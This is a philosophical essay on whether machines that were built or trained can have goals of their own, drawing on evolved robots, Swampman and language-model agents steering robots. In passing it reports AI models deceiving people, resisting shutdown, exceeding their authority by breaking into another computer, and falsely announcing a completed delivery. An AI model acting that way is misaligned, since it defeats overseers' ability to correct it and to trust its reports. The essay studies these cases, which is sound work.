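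*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the usual account of this example. It imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Each copy of the gene variant for pale wings leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for dark wings leaves 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder's aim was pale moths, not high figures. Similarly, selection favoured particular human traits, including desires for sex, children and other things that can compete with having children. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, so people today may be acting on much the same desires as their ancestors, in easier circumstances. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that, by evolution's own measure, human intelligence has been an enormous success.

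If these replies are right, contraception isn't a rebellion against a goal that evolution set us. But the example still shows that what made a trait spread can differ from what a person wants. Our ancestors didn't want to maximise copies of their genes either. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that natural selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. An AI system can learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean early in its training, so training could give it the very goal that its makers had in mind. Training could still fail to do so, since a system may understand a concept without caring about it.

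### Is departure a sign of ownership or a fault?

Suppose you train your robot to protect your capsule, which is always refrigerated. Without your noticing, the robot learns to protect cold things instead. For two centuries it still guards the capsule, because the capsule is cold. Then the refrigeration fails, and the robot leaves the capsule to guard a glacier.

This is a fault from your point of view, but guarding cold things is what the robot pursues if it plans its route to the glacier, gets around obstacles and bargains with other robots for help. A machine can stop doing what you built it for without having a goal of its own. A robot that walks in circles because of a jammed leg, for example, hasn't acquired a new goal.

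A machine can have a goal of its own without departing from the objective it was given. A woman who wants children and has five wants something that selection would have favoured, and her desire is as much her own as her sister's desire to have none. Similarly, if the robot that leaves for the glacier has its own goal, so does an equally capable robot that stays and repairs the refrigeration. Departure is evidence about which goal a system has, because it separates two goals that normally lead to the same behaviour, as the noisemaker did for the torpedo.

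Calling something a fault doesn't tell us whose goal it is, because a fault is a failure to meet somebody's standard. Guarding the glacier can be a fault by your standard and still be the robot's goal. The childless sister's desire might be a fault by natural selection's standard, if it had one, but we would still say the desire was hers.

One could accept that the robot pursues the cold but deny that this goal is fully its own, because the robot never considered whether cold things were worth guarding. Dennett's example of a robot that another robot persuades to change its mission is a more promising case of a robot having its own goal. If the persuaded robot weighed the other's reasons against its old mission and could have rejected them, it did something like what people do when they decide whether to have children. But if the other robot had found words that always worked, the persuaded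 robot would only have switched controllers.

Real departures from a designer's goal can be hard to classify. Carlsmith observes that when AI models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so to pursue recognisable goals, such as being helpful or completing a task. Some of these models may have pursued part of their design objective too far rather than found a goal of their own.

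### When the owner wakes up

Dennett's comparison is the best support for the reply that a goal can come from outside a system and still be its own. It doesn't support premise 4, because his robot learns, plans, negotiates and describes its own states. The fact that the torpedo has a maker, as the robot does, doesn't show that the torpedo is also an agent.

The set-up also removes two possible differences between design and evolution, because you can't redirect the robot while you are asleep and it will stop working if it fails to find energy. Its situation is therefore more like ours than a driverless taxi's is. But you still built it with a plan in mind. To find out whether that matters, we would need a machine that works in a way nobody planned.

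Your control may also have been only suspended. If you built in a command that makes the robot obey you whatever it has come to care about, you could wake in 2401 and order it to take itself apart. Our genes have no such command over us. If a goal isn't really yours when another person can cancel it at will, that is a reason to treat the robot differently from a human being. But this reason depends on the command, not on the robot's having a maker. You could have built the same robot without the command, and if a surgeon implanted a similar device in a person's brain, there would be the same doubt about that person's goals.

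## The robot whose controller was evolved

Nearly all machines, including Dennett's robot, were planned by a maker, whereas animals evolved, so it is hard to tell whether a machine's goals seem borrowed because it is a machine or because somebody planned them. Evolutionary robotics can separate these explanations, because engineers build the robot's body but random variation and selection produce the network that steers it. Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, describe an early robot of this kind. It evolved to return to its charger before its battery ran out, although they had never rewarded it for going there.

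### Ten days in a dark room

The robot was a Khepera, a round machine 55 millimetres across that weighed 70 grams and moved on two wheels. Eight infrared sensors around its body detected walls a few centimetres away. Two of them also measured light, and another sensor underneath detected whether the floor was dark.

Floreano and Mondada put the robot in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. A tower of small lamps in one corner provided the only light in the room. The black patch of floor beneath the tower was the charger.

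Both the battery and the charger were simulated. A full battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled as soon as the robot reached the patch. The robot's real battery lasted 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so using it would have made the experiment take about six years rather than ten days. The robot instead got its electricity through a cable, which also connected it to the computer that ran its network.

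The network had 12 inputs: eight for distance, two for light, one for the floor and one for the battery level. These fed five hidden units with recurrent connections, which drove one output for each wheel. Floreano and Mondada fixed this layout and let evolution change only the 102 numbers that set the strengths of the connections and the thresholds of the units.

The computer began with 100 networks containing random numbers. Each network in turn controlled the same robot until the battery ran out or the robot had taken 150 steps. The numbers didn't change during this time, so no network learned from its experience. The computer then copied the networks to make a new generation, tending to make more copies of the better ones. It swapped parts between some copies and slightly changed some of their numbers. Evolution continued for 240 generations, during which Floreano and Mondada occasionally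 replaced a light bulb.

### A score with no term for the charger

At each step, the computer gave the robot a score:

*V*(1 − *i*)

*V* is the average speed of the two wheels, and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. Both range from 0 to 1. A robot moving through open space with *V* at 0.8 and *i* at 0.1 scores 0.72. At the same speed beside a wall, with *i* at 0.9, it scores 0.08. A motionless robot scores 0.

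The formula therefore rewards fast movement away from obstacles and has no term for the charger, the light or the battery. The robot received no score on the black patch, and its score there would have been close to zero anyway because the walls were so near.

But a robot that recharged had longer to earn points. A network's fitness was its total score divided by 150, the maximum number of steps. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step by spinning in the middle of the arena. If it never recharges, its battery runs out after 50 steps, so its fitness is 30 ÷ 150 = 0.2. If it recharges in time and spends 10 of its 150 steps on the patch, it earns 0.6 on each of the other 140, so its fitness is 84 ÷ 150 = 0.56.

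### What the robot came to do

The best network of the last generation drove the robot across the arena at nearly full speed. The robot usually turned at the walls three or four times before heading for the charger, which it reached with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for less than two more seconds. It then turned round and left almost immediately.

To check that the robot's behavior depended on its battery level, Floreano and Mondada started it from four places equally far from the charger. It avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when it had at most six steps left. With the lamps off, it spent its last 18 steps driving in circles in the middle of the arena, probably looking for the light.

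The robot missed the charger from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimetres. Floreano and Mondada repeated the result with different initial numbers. But when they added small obstacles to the arena, the robots could reach the charger from only a few places, even after almost 1,000 hours of further evolution.

One of the five hidden units seemed to track both charge and position. As the robot drove around, this unit's activity mostly stayed low until the battery was running down, then rose until the robot reached the charger. To look for a map, Floreano and Mondada held the feedback among the hidden units constant and recorded this unit's activity with the robot at regularly spaced points. Nearby points produced similar activity, and the pattern changed when the robot faced the other way. They compare the unit to cells in and near a rat's hippocampus that respond to the animal's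 location or the direction of its head, but stress that the likeness is only in function.

This is weaker evidence of a map than the floor plans in the blind navigator's memory. With the feedback held constant, the unit's activity could depend only on the battery level and what the sensors detected at that moment. The pattern may therefore reflect little more than how bright each place was and how close the walls were. The robot couldn't navigate properly without its recurrent connections, but that doesn't show whether they carried a map or helped in some other way.

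### Is homing the robot's own goal?

The robot steers toward the charger from many places and by different routes, so it has a navigation goal. It is less clear how to describe the goal. If we moved the lamps to the opposite corner and left the black patch where it was, the robot would probably head for the lamps when its battery got low and run out of charge there. That would suggest it seeks light when its battery reading is low, as the torpedo seeks noise, although seeking light evolved because it led to the charger.

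Floreano and Mondada describe homing as a sub-goal that the robot created itself. They contrast it with an earlier experiment in which they rewarded a Khepera for driving fast, straight and clear of obstacles. They concede that such a robot can hardly be called autonomous, because the experimenter dictates its behaviour. In the homing experiment they removed the reward for driving straight, and the robot started homing, which the reward formula did not describe.

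A behaviour isn't the robot's own goal just because nobody specified it. In the earlier experiment, the robots came to drive with their six-sensor side in front, because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners. Nobody had specified this direction either, but it was a feature of how the robots drove, not something they were trying to achieve. Homing is a better candidate for a goal because the robot corrects its path toward the charger, and does so only when it needs to recharge.

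The case against is that people arranged almost everything that made homing useful. They wrote the formula, placed the charger under the only light, gave the robot a sensor for its battery and decided that an empty battery would end its turn. Although the formula contained no term for homing, the researchers ran the experiment to see whether the robot would discover the charger, and they hoped it would.

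Suppose two parents leave a piano open, hoping their daughter will take it up, and she does. Their plan helps explain why she wants to play, but the wish is still hers. Similarly, the researchers' hopes don't show that homing is their goal instead of the robot's. The comparison removes one reason for denying that the robot has anything like a wish, but it doesn't show that the robot has one.

Homing helped the robots score well, much as hunger helped animals reproduce. If hunger gives an animal a goal of its own, we need some other reason to deny that homing is the robot's own goal.

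Floreano and Mondada suggested making the process more natural by dropping the formula and copying the robots that lived longest. This would remove people's preference for fast movement from the process, but people would still have decided what counted as living, which may be a more serious problem.

### A robot with nothing to lose

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that a system needs a closed loop of sensing and movement to have purposes of its own, but that this loop is not enough. The system must also generate its own identity, so that it would cease to exist as that system if its activity stopped. And it must regulate its interaction with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive. A living cell, such as the bacterium, does both.

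The homing robot partly meets the second requirement, since it responded differently to the light as its battery ran down. But the battery was simulated by a number in a computer. When the number reached zero, the motors still had power from the cable, and the computer loaded the next network into the same robot. The same robot was used for all 24,000 turns, so it did not cease to exist when the battery ran out.

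Froese and Ziemke illustrate this kind of limit with an imaginary robot that has to keep moving without falling off a table. We could add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. If it crossed the middle, it would fail by our rule, but crossing would make no difference to the robot. The simulated battery is more like this added rule than like the edge of the table.

A real battery would not satisfy Froese and Ziemke either, because a robot without power just waits until somebody recharges it. They also consider EcoBot-II, a robot designed to get its energy from living microbes that break down organic matter. Even if it could gather enough organic matter to keep itself going, they would not say it had a metabolism, because it would not produce its own parts. But they point out that the microbes and the robot's foraging would have some of the mutual dependence found in a living thing.

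Froese and Ziemke don't think artificial evolution can solve the problem by itself. A program needs individuals to select among, and somebody has to specify roughly what these are. In the homing experiment, people supplied the body and the layout of the network before evolution changed anything. Froese and Ziemke want engineers to design conditions in which an agent would form itself, and they call this task the hard problem of their approach.

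Froese and Di Paolo, in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, explore whether artificial evolution could at least produce simulations of systems that constitute themselves, which they describe as elusive so far. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, report that artificial agents that physically constitute themselves have proved difficult to build. They turn instead to patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves, as a habit does. The homing robot probably doesn't meet this standard, because the numbers in its controller stay the same whether or not it goes home. Its tendency to seek light would remain just as strong if it stopped going home, whereas a smoker's habit can weaken if the smoker stops.

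Di Paolo evolved simulated robots that are closer to having such a habit. They had to approach lights and keep the activity of their artificial neurons within a certain range. When a neuron's activity left that range, its incoming connections changed until the activity returned. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, so that they turned away from lights. This disturbed the neurons, and their connections changed. Unlike a torpedo with crossed microphone leads, which would never correct itself, some robots eventually started approaching lights again, although they had never met this problem during evolution.

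Froese and Ziemke regard this as a useful model of how an organism adapts, but not as an agent with its own goals, because the range of acceptable activity still came from outside. They add that the link between that range and approaching lights is largely arbitrary. The neurons could have settled into that range while the robot was still driving the wrong way.

These requirements explain why failing to reach the charger is not bad for the homing robot, but they don't show as clearly that the robot isn't pursuing the charger. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that logic alone doesn't require a meaningful perspective to depend on metabolism, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent a theory it supports. The hunger striker, whose own goal threatens her survival, is a difficulty for that theory too.

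### Copying the network by hand

Suppose somebody copies the best network's 102 numbers into a new Khepera in an identical arena. The new robot will behave like the old one, apart from small differences caused by sensor noise and friction, but it has not been through ten days of evolution. If homing is the old robot's goal because of how it evolved, is it the new robot's goal too?

The new robot has its numbers because earlier networks with similar numbers kept the old robot's battery charged and scored well. Those numbers were copied into the new robot, but evolution in the experiment also worked by copying numbers from one network to another, and Floreano and Mondada loaded the best network back into the old robot before they tested it. If homing has a selected function in the old robot, the copy probably inherits that function, much as a child's heart inherits its function from the hearts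 of the child's ancestors.

We can remove the history completely by supposing that a program fills a third robot's network with random numbers and happens to produce the same 102. This is possible, though the chance would be one in 10¹⁰² even if each number had only ten possible values. The third robot would return to the charger as reliably as the others, but no earlier success would explain why its network has those numbers.

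| Robot | Why it has these numbers | Does its homing have a selected function? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved | Earlier networks with similar numbers scored well | Yes |
| Copied by hand | Somebody copied the evolved network | Probably |
| Matched by chance | No reason | No |

A smaller accident of this kind must have happened during the experiment. Selection could not favour returning to the charger until some network had done it, and the first network to do so did it because of its random starting numbers or a random change. On a selected-function theory, that first return had no function, although the same behaviour in the network's descendants did.

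### Swampman

Davidson raised the same problem about people in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

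According to Davidson, Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he "never cognized anything in the first place". Davidson did not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he made, or have any thoughts. The example has become a standard test for theories of content, and Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) opens with it.

Davidson's reasoning concerns Swampman's own past, whereas selected functions can come from the past of a whole lineage. This matters for the robot copied by hand, which has never been in the arena. By Davidson's reasoning, it could not recognise the charger on its first trip, but on a selected-function theory, the success of the earlier networks could be enough for its states to be about the charger.

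Davidson seems right that Swampman can't remember Davidson's friends, however vivid his apparent memories, because we can recognise or remember a friend only if we have met them before. But it doesn't follow that Swampman has no thoughts at all. If he jumps out of the way of an oncoming lorry, it seems natural to say that he saw it and wanted to avoid it, and neither obviously requires him to have encountered a lorry before.

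### What each side must accept

According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, if content depends on selected functions, then when Swampman first appears, either his mental states have no content or he has no mental states except perhaps feelings. In an informal survey of the author's colleagues, this was the most important reason for rejecting such theories. Defenders of these theories have to say that Swampman doesn't believe there is a lorry in the road, even though his brain is in exactly the same state as that of a person who does.

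They can reply that they are explaining what content is in real creatures, as chemists explain what water is, and that our reactions to an impossible coincidence are a poor guide to that. The reply has some force, since nobody expects to meet Swampman. But it helps less with machines, because an engineer could work out 102 suitable numbers and type them in without any process of selection, and we would still have to decide whether that robot's states had content of their own.

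*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes, as a compromise, that content depends on structures that persist for a certain kind of causal reason. On one reading, Swampman could soon qualify without ancestors. After a week, the parts of his brain that help him find food would remain partly because they had helped him find food. The robot that matched by chance would not qualify in this way, because its numbers would stay the same even if it never reached the charger.

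On other theories, function depends only on a system's present structure. *Teleological Functionalism* contrasts selectionist accounts of function with systems-theoretic ones, which generally treat a part's function as its contribution to the whole system. On such an account, the three robots have the same functions because their parts make the same contributions now, and Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood as soon as it starts to beat.

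These theories have difficulty explaining error. Suppose that each of the three robots, with its battery running down, drives to a desk lamp that has no charger beneath it. A selected-function theorist can say that the evolved robot has made a mistake, because light-seeking spread by leading earlier robots to a charger. Godfrey-Smith counts this ability to explain error among the advantages of selected-function theories. If the chance robot has never been anywhere with a charger, it is hard to find anything in its present structure that makes the desk lamp the wrong place to go. To say that the robot is supposed to keep its battery charged, we would need a reason to choose that effect over its others, such as amusing visitors.

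Self-maintenance is one such reason. Froese and Ziemke identify a living thing by how it is organised, not by where it came from. Swampman would therefore have purposes as soon as his body began to maintain itself, but none of the three robots would have any. Kiverstein and colleagues, who work in the same tradition, do include history. They hold that a state in a living system gets its meaning from the system's history as well as its structure and dynamics.

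Neither side gives much support to the idea that being made by somebody prevents a machine from having its own goals. If only present structure matters, it makes no difference whether evolution, an engineer or an accident produced the robot. If selection matters, artificial evolution may well count, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that defenders of these theories usually accept natural selection "or some other similar process". A critic could object that this selection depended on a formula that people wrote, but the formula did not include the charger, and homing succeeded because of how the robot, the light and the battery worked together in the arena.

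History matters more clearly for responsible agency. If Davidson had promised to return a book, Swampman would be wrong to think he had made the promise, and we couldn't blame him for anything Davidson did before the lightning struck. But if Swampman threw a stone through a neighbour's window the next day, it would be strange to excuse him because he had no evolutionary history.

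## The language-model agent trained on human text

The reply about built-in goals relies on upbringing as well as evolution, and none of the machines discussed so far had much of an upbringing. A language-model agent comes closer, because its makers train it on human writing, reward some of its behaviour and discourage the rest, and then give it instructions in ordinary language. If parents and teachers can give a child goals that are still the child's own, perhaps training can do the same for a machine.

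### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wanted to program a computer to converse so well that a questioner would struggle to tell it from a person. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. To save time, he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it.

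He didn't expect anyone to build a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution:

| Building a child machine | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the machine | Mutation |
| Judgement of the experimenter | Natural selection |

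Turing hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it. He therefore regarded it as an advantage that his machine would have an author with intentions.

For the education that follows, Turing suggested building the machine so that a punishment signal makes the events leading up to it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to recur. He noted that the machine need not have feelings for these definitions to apply.

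Rewards and punishments convey very little information, however. Suppose a pupil has to discover the next word of a poem from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the teacher answers only yes or no. Fifteen answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 words, so they may not be enough even if the pupil asks the best possible questions. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, through which the teacher could give orders in a language. In his example, the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine stores two facts: that the teacher said this, and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it infers the order itself, which it adds to its established facts. The machine is built to carry out orders established in this way, so it starts the homework.

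Turing's machine carries out any order it accepts, whereas a human pupil can understand an order, trust the teacher and still go out to play. Turing pointed out that a teacher will often know very little about what happens inside a learning machine, which makes it odd to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. But a teacher who can't explain how the machine works may still have chosen all of its goals.

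### From predicting text to passing the butter

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. During pretraining, a program runs it on human writing and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that came next. The model's error is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that word, so raising *p* from ¼ to ½ reduces the error from 2 bits to 1. Because the text always contains the right answer, pretraining avoids the slow guessing that worried Turing. Developers then typically add reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at tasks.

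A model that answers one question and stops has no perception-action loop. To make an agent, developers connect it to a program that carries out some of what it writes. The model reads an instruction and writes a command, such as a web search or a movement of a robot. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. The model's network usually doesn't change during this loop, and the growing text provides much of the memory that the hidden state provided for the simulated navigator.

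In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested such a loop at Andon Labs by connecting six models to a small wheeled robot. At each step, the model could drive or turn the robot, take a photograph, look at a map, send the robot to a point on the map, or exchange messages with people. The robot's own software planned paths and avoided obstacles, so its feedback loop ran inside the model's.

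The robot's overall job was to bring somebody butter. Each model tried each of these tasks five times, and three people who didn't know the layout operated the robot with the same tools.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out the bag likely to hold butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left the place marked on the map | 0% | 100% |
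| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

Over all six tasks, the people averaged 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 37% and GPT-5 30%. A version of Gemini with extra training for robots averaged only 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. With only five attempts per task, a single success changed the score for that task by 20 percentage points, so the ranking of the models isn't very reliable.

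The model was less capable than even its 60% success rate for reaching the kitchen suggests. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, even when walls were in the way. Sharrock and colleagues think Claude succeeded mostly by luck, because its failed attempts happened to move the robot around a corner until the kitchen was within 4 metres. The blind navigator handled walls far better, but it had been trained for that task, while most of these models had not been trained to control a robot.

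The failed deliveries raise the same question as the torpedo that hit a noisemaker. A robot that drives to an empty desk reaches the place on its map but brings nobody butter. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. These models may have been pursuing "go to the desk and announce a delivery", or they may have been pursuing the delivery itself and wrongly believed that someone was there to take it. We could test this by making sure that the model has registered the empty desk. If it reports that nobody is there and still announces a delivery, a false belief no longer explains the failure.

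What a model writes about its own situation can be poor evidence about its goals. During early development, the robot's battery was running down and its dock had stopped working, but the program kept repeating the instruction to dock. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of text, including a musical about docking, a request for an exorcism and an announcement that the system had become conscious. Human writing contains many stories about machines breaking down like this, and the model had borrowed a famous line from the film *2001*. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode in newer models. The evolved homing robot wrote nothing, but it went home only when its battery was low, which was better evidence about what it pursued.

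### Newer robots

Language models have since become much better at steering robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models direct a four-legged robot through a separate controller that handled its walking. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation and spatial reasoning tasks. Models still failed when they needed a stable memory of where things were. Progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 was 24 points better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored 3% at finding a way around invisible walls, while Opus 4.6 scored 15%.

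In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test in which nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that all nine got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, although the room layouts were new to them. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score, 71 out of 100, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

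Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a humanoid robot that tidied a kitchen it had never seen. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, decided where the robot should look, and the system built a simulated copy of the kitchen that kept track of where things were when they were out of sight. If the robot failed to grasp something, it tried another grip or moved, and if that didn't help, Astra made a new plan. The researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and the robot stands still while Astra plans its next step. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* also reports pauses of several seconds when Astra controls robot arms directly.

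These pauses slow the loop but don't break it, so the argument's first three premises apply to a language-model agent that steers a robot, at least while it has a destination.

### Is training an upbringing?

Training most closely resembles an upbringing in how it transmits culture. Children pick up words, manners and ambitions from people who weren't trying to teach them, and a model picks up patterns from millions of people who mostly weren't writing for it. But a baby wants food and to be held before anyone teaches it anything, while a language model starts pretraining as a network of random numbers with no wants. Pretraining therefore has to supply some of what a child inherits as well as what a child is taught, which makes Turing's division between heredity and education hard to apply.

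The developer has more say over the later stages. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in 2026, that describes the character and values the company wants them to have. The constitution gives a version of the reply about evolution and upbringing, suggesting that Claude's preferences may matter even though training shaped them. Users and other companies then add their own aims. Sharrock and colleagues told their models that they were a robot office manager called Andon-E. They gave Andon-E an aim even for its spare time, which was to put itself in the best position to help in future.

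Children can refuse, bargain and grow up to reject their parents' religion, and their parents can't return them to an earlier state. A model can also refuse a request, but often because its developer trained it to refuse requests of that kind. If a model resists something its developer wants, as some have resisted shutdown, the developer can go back to an earlier copy and train it differently. This control, like the command that could override Dennett's robot, is a better reason to doubt that the model's goals are its own than the fact that they came from outside.

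Anthropic's constitution invites the model to disagree with it, but acknowledges that the model's agreement is not strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it produced that agreement. The same problem arises for someone who grows up in a strict sect and sincerely endorses its rules. We trust the endorsement more if the person has met outsiders, heard their objections and been free to leave. A language model's pretraining text includes objections to almost any value, but we don't know whether a good objection could change what the model pursues or only what it writes about its values.

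Children also keep learning from what they do. Sharrock and colleagues cleared the text between tasks, so a model that got lost in one task began the next with no record of it. Artificial Analysis gave its models five practice runs per task and let them save instructions for later. The networks stayed the same, but the saved instructions could affect later runs and, in principle, could record a change of aim as well as a better technique. Some agents therefore lack lasting learning because of how people set them up, and people can set up others differently.

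An upbringing is also supposed to benefit the child. Anthropic gains commercially from Claude, and acknowledges in Claude's constitution that Claude can't consent or quit as a human employee can, and isn't paid. If Claude has interests, this arrangement may be unfair to it, but unfair treatment wouldn't show that Claude isn't an agent. Parents who raise a son only to work on their farm wrong him, but he is still an agent when he ploughs a field.

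Developers reported in 2026 that some of their models had acted beyond what they were authorised to do. This doesn't by itself show that a model has goals of its own. An agent told to repair a program might break into another computer to get a missing file. It has exceeded its authority, but it may still be pursuing the repair. It might also have misunderstood the limits, or copied what people do in similar situations. Better evidence would be a model that pursued the same unassigned goal across many unrelated tasks and sacrificed success at those tasks to achieve it.

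### One set of conditions, two verdicts

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity to language models, including models extended with tools. They deny that these models have autonomous agency. A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself by its activity, and it doesn't generate its own norms. It meets the asymmetry condition only in part, because it isn't the lasting source of its interaction with the world. They describe ChatGPT as a linguistic automaton that can carry out purposefully structured tasks without having a purpose of its own.

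Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use the same 2009 account and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They combine it with Floridi and Sanders's account of artificial agents, drop individuality as a separate condition, and end up with four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They argue that systems based on large models meet these conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI, even though users set the initial goals. They take normativity to mean only that goals guide behaviour, as Popa did.

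So Barandiaran and Almendros disagree with Wissuchek and Zschech less about language models than about what a system needs to be an agent. Both pairs accept that a model can work toward an objective that a person supplied. Wissuchek and Zschech count this as a functional kind of agency that requires no mental states, and a user who wants to know what the system might do has good reason to adopt their definition. But the definition is no argument against Barandiaran and Almendros, because it drops their requirement that the norm be the system's own. That requirement depends on the link between norms and self-maintenance, which the case of the hunger striker calls into question.

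Wissuchek and Zschech's extra conditions include adaptability, and they cite continuous training as one reason large models are adaptable. In the butter test, the model could adapt to a failed turn within a task, but nothing it did there retrained it. If adaptability requires lasting change, the model meets the condition only together with its developer, much as the driverless car passed the reversed-steering test only with the engineers who retrain it.

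### What kind of training makes an agent?

Butlin's work suggests that how a system learned matters more than who taught it. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learners are agents but systems trained only by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a system learns to give a better output for each input, as a photograph classifier does. A reinforcement learner can also learn to use the effects of its outputs on later inputs. One trained to reach a kitchen might first turn away from it to get to a corridor that leads there.

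Pretraining is closer to supervised learning, because the text already fixes what comes next and the model's guess doesn't change it. On Butlin's distinction, a language model that has only been pretrained would not be an agent. One that has also been trained on long tasks, with a reward for the final result, has a much stronger claim to being one.

The training text creates a difficulty because the people who wrote it were pursuing goals. Suppose a model that has only had pretraining reads the start of an expert's log of a search through a building, and a program carries out each step the model adds. To continue the log well, the model has to write what a competent searcher would do after finding a locked door. It might reach the kitchen and recover from disturbances on the way, although no reward taught it to use the effects of its actions. We could say that it only imitates an agent, but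 its behaviour alone would not support that distinction if it found new routes as reliably as a model trained by reinforcement learning. Butlin's view would then face the problem that Räz faced with the copied navigator.

### What does a chatbot want?

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply an interpretationist view of desire, close to Dennett's intentional stance, to a chatbot.

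We can predict far more of what a chatbot does by assuming that it wants to help the user than by assuming that it wants only to predict the next word, which is what pretraining rewarded. If a chatbot wanted its text to be predictable, we would expect it to turn every conversation toward something easy to predict, such as repeating one word, and chatbots don't generally do this. Next-word prediction is part of the design objective, but we shouldn't assume that a system pursues the measure that shaped it, just as we shouldn't assume that human beings pursue genetic fitness.

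Attributing desires to a system is less useful for predicting its behaviour when that behaviour is erratic. Given the instruction "pass the butter", Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a joke from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot learns that its only purpose is to pass butter. It replied with the robot's lines and offered to help with something else, but didn't deliver the butter. Llama 4 Maverick refused some tasks because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that people would put things on its tray. We can find a desire that fits each episode, but if every episode needs a different one, we can't use them to predict what the model will do next. A language model that plays many characters may have a clear goal within one conversation but none that persists across all its conversations.

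The desires that interpretation reveals may also depend on the whole system, including its instructions. If Andon-E's instructions changed from office manager to security guard, the best interpretation of the same network would change too. A person also behaves differently at work and at home, but usually keeps some concerns in both places and can object when a job conflicts with them. If a model refuses the same harmful request in every role, the refusal is a better candidate for something the model itself cares about than any task it is given.

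### Five elements and a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, the September 2026 paper that criticised feedback accounts for not explaining how a target becomes active, proposes that an agent needs at least five elements: perception of its situation, intent that holds its commitments, a way of weighing what matters now, constraints on what it may do, and feedback that revises these based on what happens next. On this account, a system that completely lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is.

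The butter robot probably passes, because it needs each element only in part. It has photographs and a map, an instruction, limits on what it may do, and reports of what its actions achieved. It is weakest at weighing what matters, as it showed when it left before anyone had taken the butter. The simple torpedo fails because it has no way to weigh one consideration against another. Premise 4 is therefore false under this proposal, which does not require an agent to be alive or conscious. The proposal is purely theoretical.

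The paper also separates the origin of a goal from authority over the system. An agent is delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning that they have authorised it to act on their behalf and can revoke that authorisation. It is autonomous if nobody holds such a mandate, even if its goals came from outside. On this view, the butter robot is a delegated agent because Andon Labs can withdraw its authority, not because Andon Labs gave it the job. The paper treats ownership as separate from holding a mandate, since a company might run an agent that acts for somebody else and be able to switch it off.

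This usefully separates control from origin, but it doesn't tell us whether a goal is the agent's own. If Andon Labs gave up its mandate but left the robot running with the same instructions, the robot would become autonomous without any change in what it pursued or how it chose. The paper also suggests that a system can lose agency by drifting outside its authority. That fits the paper's focus on assistants that stay answerable to their users, but it is implausible about agency in general, since an accountant who steals from a client exceeds their authority and is still an agent.

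### Robust agency and moral status

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), considers two routes by which AI systems could matter morally for their own sake, consciousness and what it calls robust agency. Robust agency means pursuing goals through particular kinds of mental states and processes, so pursuing a goal very effectively is not enough.

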